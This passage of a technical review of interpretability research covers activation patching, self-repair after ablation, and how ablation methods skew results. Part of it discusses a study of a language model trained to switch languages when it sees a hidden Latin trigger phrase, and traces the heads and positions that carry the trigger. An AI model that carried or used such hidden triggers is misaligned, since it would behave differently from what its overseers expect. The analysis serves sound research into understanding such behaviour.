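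Garg and Beck used activation patching to see where in the model the damage mattered. They ran the corrupted input but replaced some of its activations with those from the clean input, then measured how much the score of the correct token changed. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching clean positions had the larger effect, and in late layers nearly all of the effect came from patching the final position. The pretrained models showed a similar shift.

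This shows that attention moves the relevant information between positions, but not necessarily that the model repairs it. The model's prediction comes from the final position, so an uncorrected error would have to end up there too. Comparing successes with failures is more informative. In the ten-layer model, the final position's activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with its clean version when the answer was right, and about 0.40 by the last layer when it was wrong.

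Tolerance of corruption also depended on training. The ten-layer model's accuracy originally fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. After further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, its accuracy didn't fall that far until 90% were corrupted, and its accuracy on clean sequences barely changed. The layers were no wider than before, so width alone didn't determine how much corruption the model could tolerate.

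Some information has no copy at other tokens, so spreading it over heads and coordinates does not protect it when the whole vector is lost. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines a model trained to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. About ten attention heads together accounted for 20–25% of the effect in the early layers, and no single head accounted for more than about 3%. All of them wrote to the last position, and corrupting the vector there at any layer stopped the switch.

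### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, later components often change their output in a way that partly offsets the loss. This is called self-repair, and it can flatten a damage curve whether or not features overlap.

Gupta and colleagues measured it on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Some attention heads retrieve the name and raise its score, while others, called copy-suppression heads, lower it. If retrieval heads worth D are lost, the fall in Mary's lead over John is

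H = D − R − B − N.

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 units of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from suppression that disappeared because there was less to suppress (R), 0.51 from the net change in all other components (B), and 0.14 from the effect of normalisation (N).

In six Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed retrieval heads that contributed about 0.8. The small models made up for nearly all of the loss, and the large ones for much less. The researchers then repeated the test while holding selected compensating heads at their normal output.

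| Model | Loss removed directly | Fall in output | Fall with compensating heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The smallest model did slightly better after the damage, but only because other heads adjusted. In the larger models, the selected heads still helped, but the net repair was smaller. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits. The share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily.

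This is compatible with the finding that removing a French neuron hurts a larger model less. That experiment removed one neuron from each model regardless of how much it contributed, whereas Gupta and colleagues matched the size of the contribution they removed.

Self-repair sounds like a backup system that switches on after damage, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it is already at work in the undamaged model. They studied how models judge statements true or false. One or two neurons carried about half of the effect, and they varied the signal λ in those neurons from 1 (normal) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later component followed a straight line,

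E(λ) = a + γλ.

If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight that opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength. Suppose the signal contributes 4 to the correct answer and the counterweight subtracts 30% of it, leaving 2.8. Removing half the signal leaves 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, and removing all of it leaves 0. The output falls linearly as the signal is removed, and it loses 2.8 in total instead of 4, although no component has switched on.

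Of the 81 downstream components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues selected components linked to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. They also tested only one main task.

### How the choice of corruption changes the result

Ahmad and colleagues' scale also shows why different ways of removing a component can give different results. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. Replacing its value with the average, 4, removes the distinction, so λ is 0. Setting it to zero instead damages the answer for a true statement, because zero lies far beyond the value for "false", at λ = −4. For a false statement, zero lies at λ = 4, which reinforces the answer by making the signal for "false" four times as strong.

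Kulumba and colleagues found a similar problem with corrupted tokens. They corrupted the Latin phrase either by replacing its embeddings with Gaussian noise, a standard method, or by substituting common English words. They then ran their model with the clean activation restored at the last position in one layer and measured how much of the switch to French returned.

| Layer restored | Recovery with Gaussian noise | Recovery with neutral words |
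|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 47% |
| 7, 15 and 31 | within about 3 points of neutral words | within about 3 points of Gaussian noise |

At layer 3, the last position appears to hold almost none of the relevant information when tested with Gaussian noise, but nearly half when tested with neutral words. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the difference to the heads in layers 4 to 7, which still have to read the other positions of the phrase. Noise gives these heads unusable input, and in six of ten cases it made the model produce garbage such as repeated characters or code fragments. Neutral words replace the phrase with ordinary text.

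A steep curve under Gaussian noise may mean that the model has received input unlike anything in its training, not that the information was fragile. Neutral words avoid this problem, but they add features of their own, so using them isn't pure deletion either.

### Isolating the effect of overlap

An experiment that attributes gentle decline to superposition would first have to exclude the other causes.

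| Other cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Redundancy across tokens | Use a property that no other word implies, such as a random name, and damage it at every position that holds a copy |
| Self-repair | Hold later components at their undamaged output, as Gupta and colleagues did |
| Massive activations and rescaling | Leave the few huge coordinates alone and keep the normalisation scale fixed |
| Ranked removal and averaging | Remove parts at random and report individual runs |
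| Unnatural input | Repeat the test with a second kind of corruption |

A gradual decline that remained after all of these controls would show only that features are spread over many coordinates. To test for overlap, one could keep the damage the same and change which other features are active. Suppose a target feature has the value 1 and counts as present when its readout exceeds 0.5. If one other feature is active and its direction is perpendicular to the target's, the target should disappear, on average, when half of the coordinates have been zeroed at random. With an overlap of −0.3, the readout starts at 0.7 and the target should disappear when 29% have been zeroed, while with an overlap of +0.3 it should disappear at 62%. If features did not overlap, changing the other feature would make no difference on average.

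None of the damage studies described here made this comparison. It would be easy in a toy network but harder in a language model, where it would require reliable feature directions and where later layers might use readout vectors that cancel part of the overlap. The other feature should also be unrelated in meaning to the target, because a related feature could help the model recover the target even if the two shared no dimensions.
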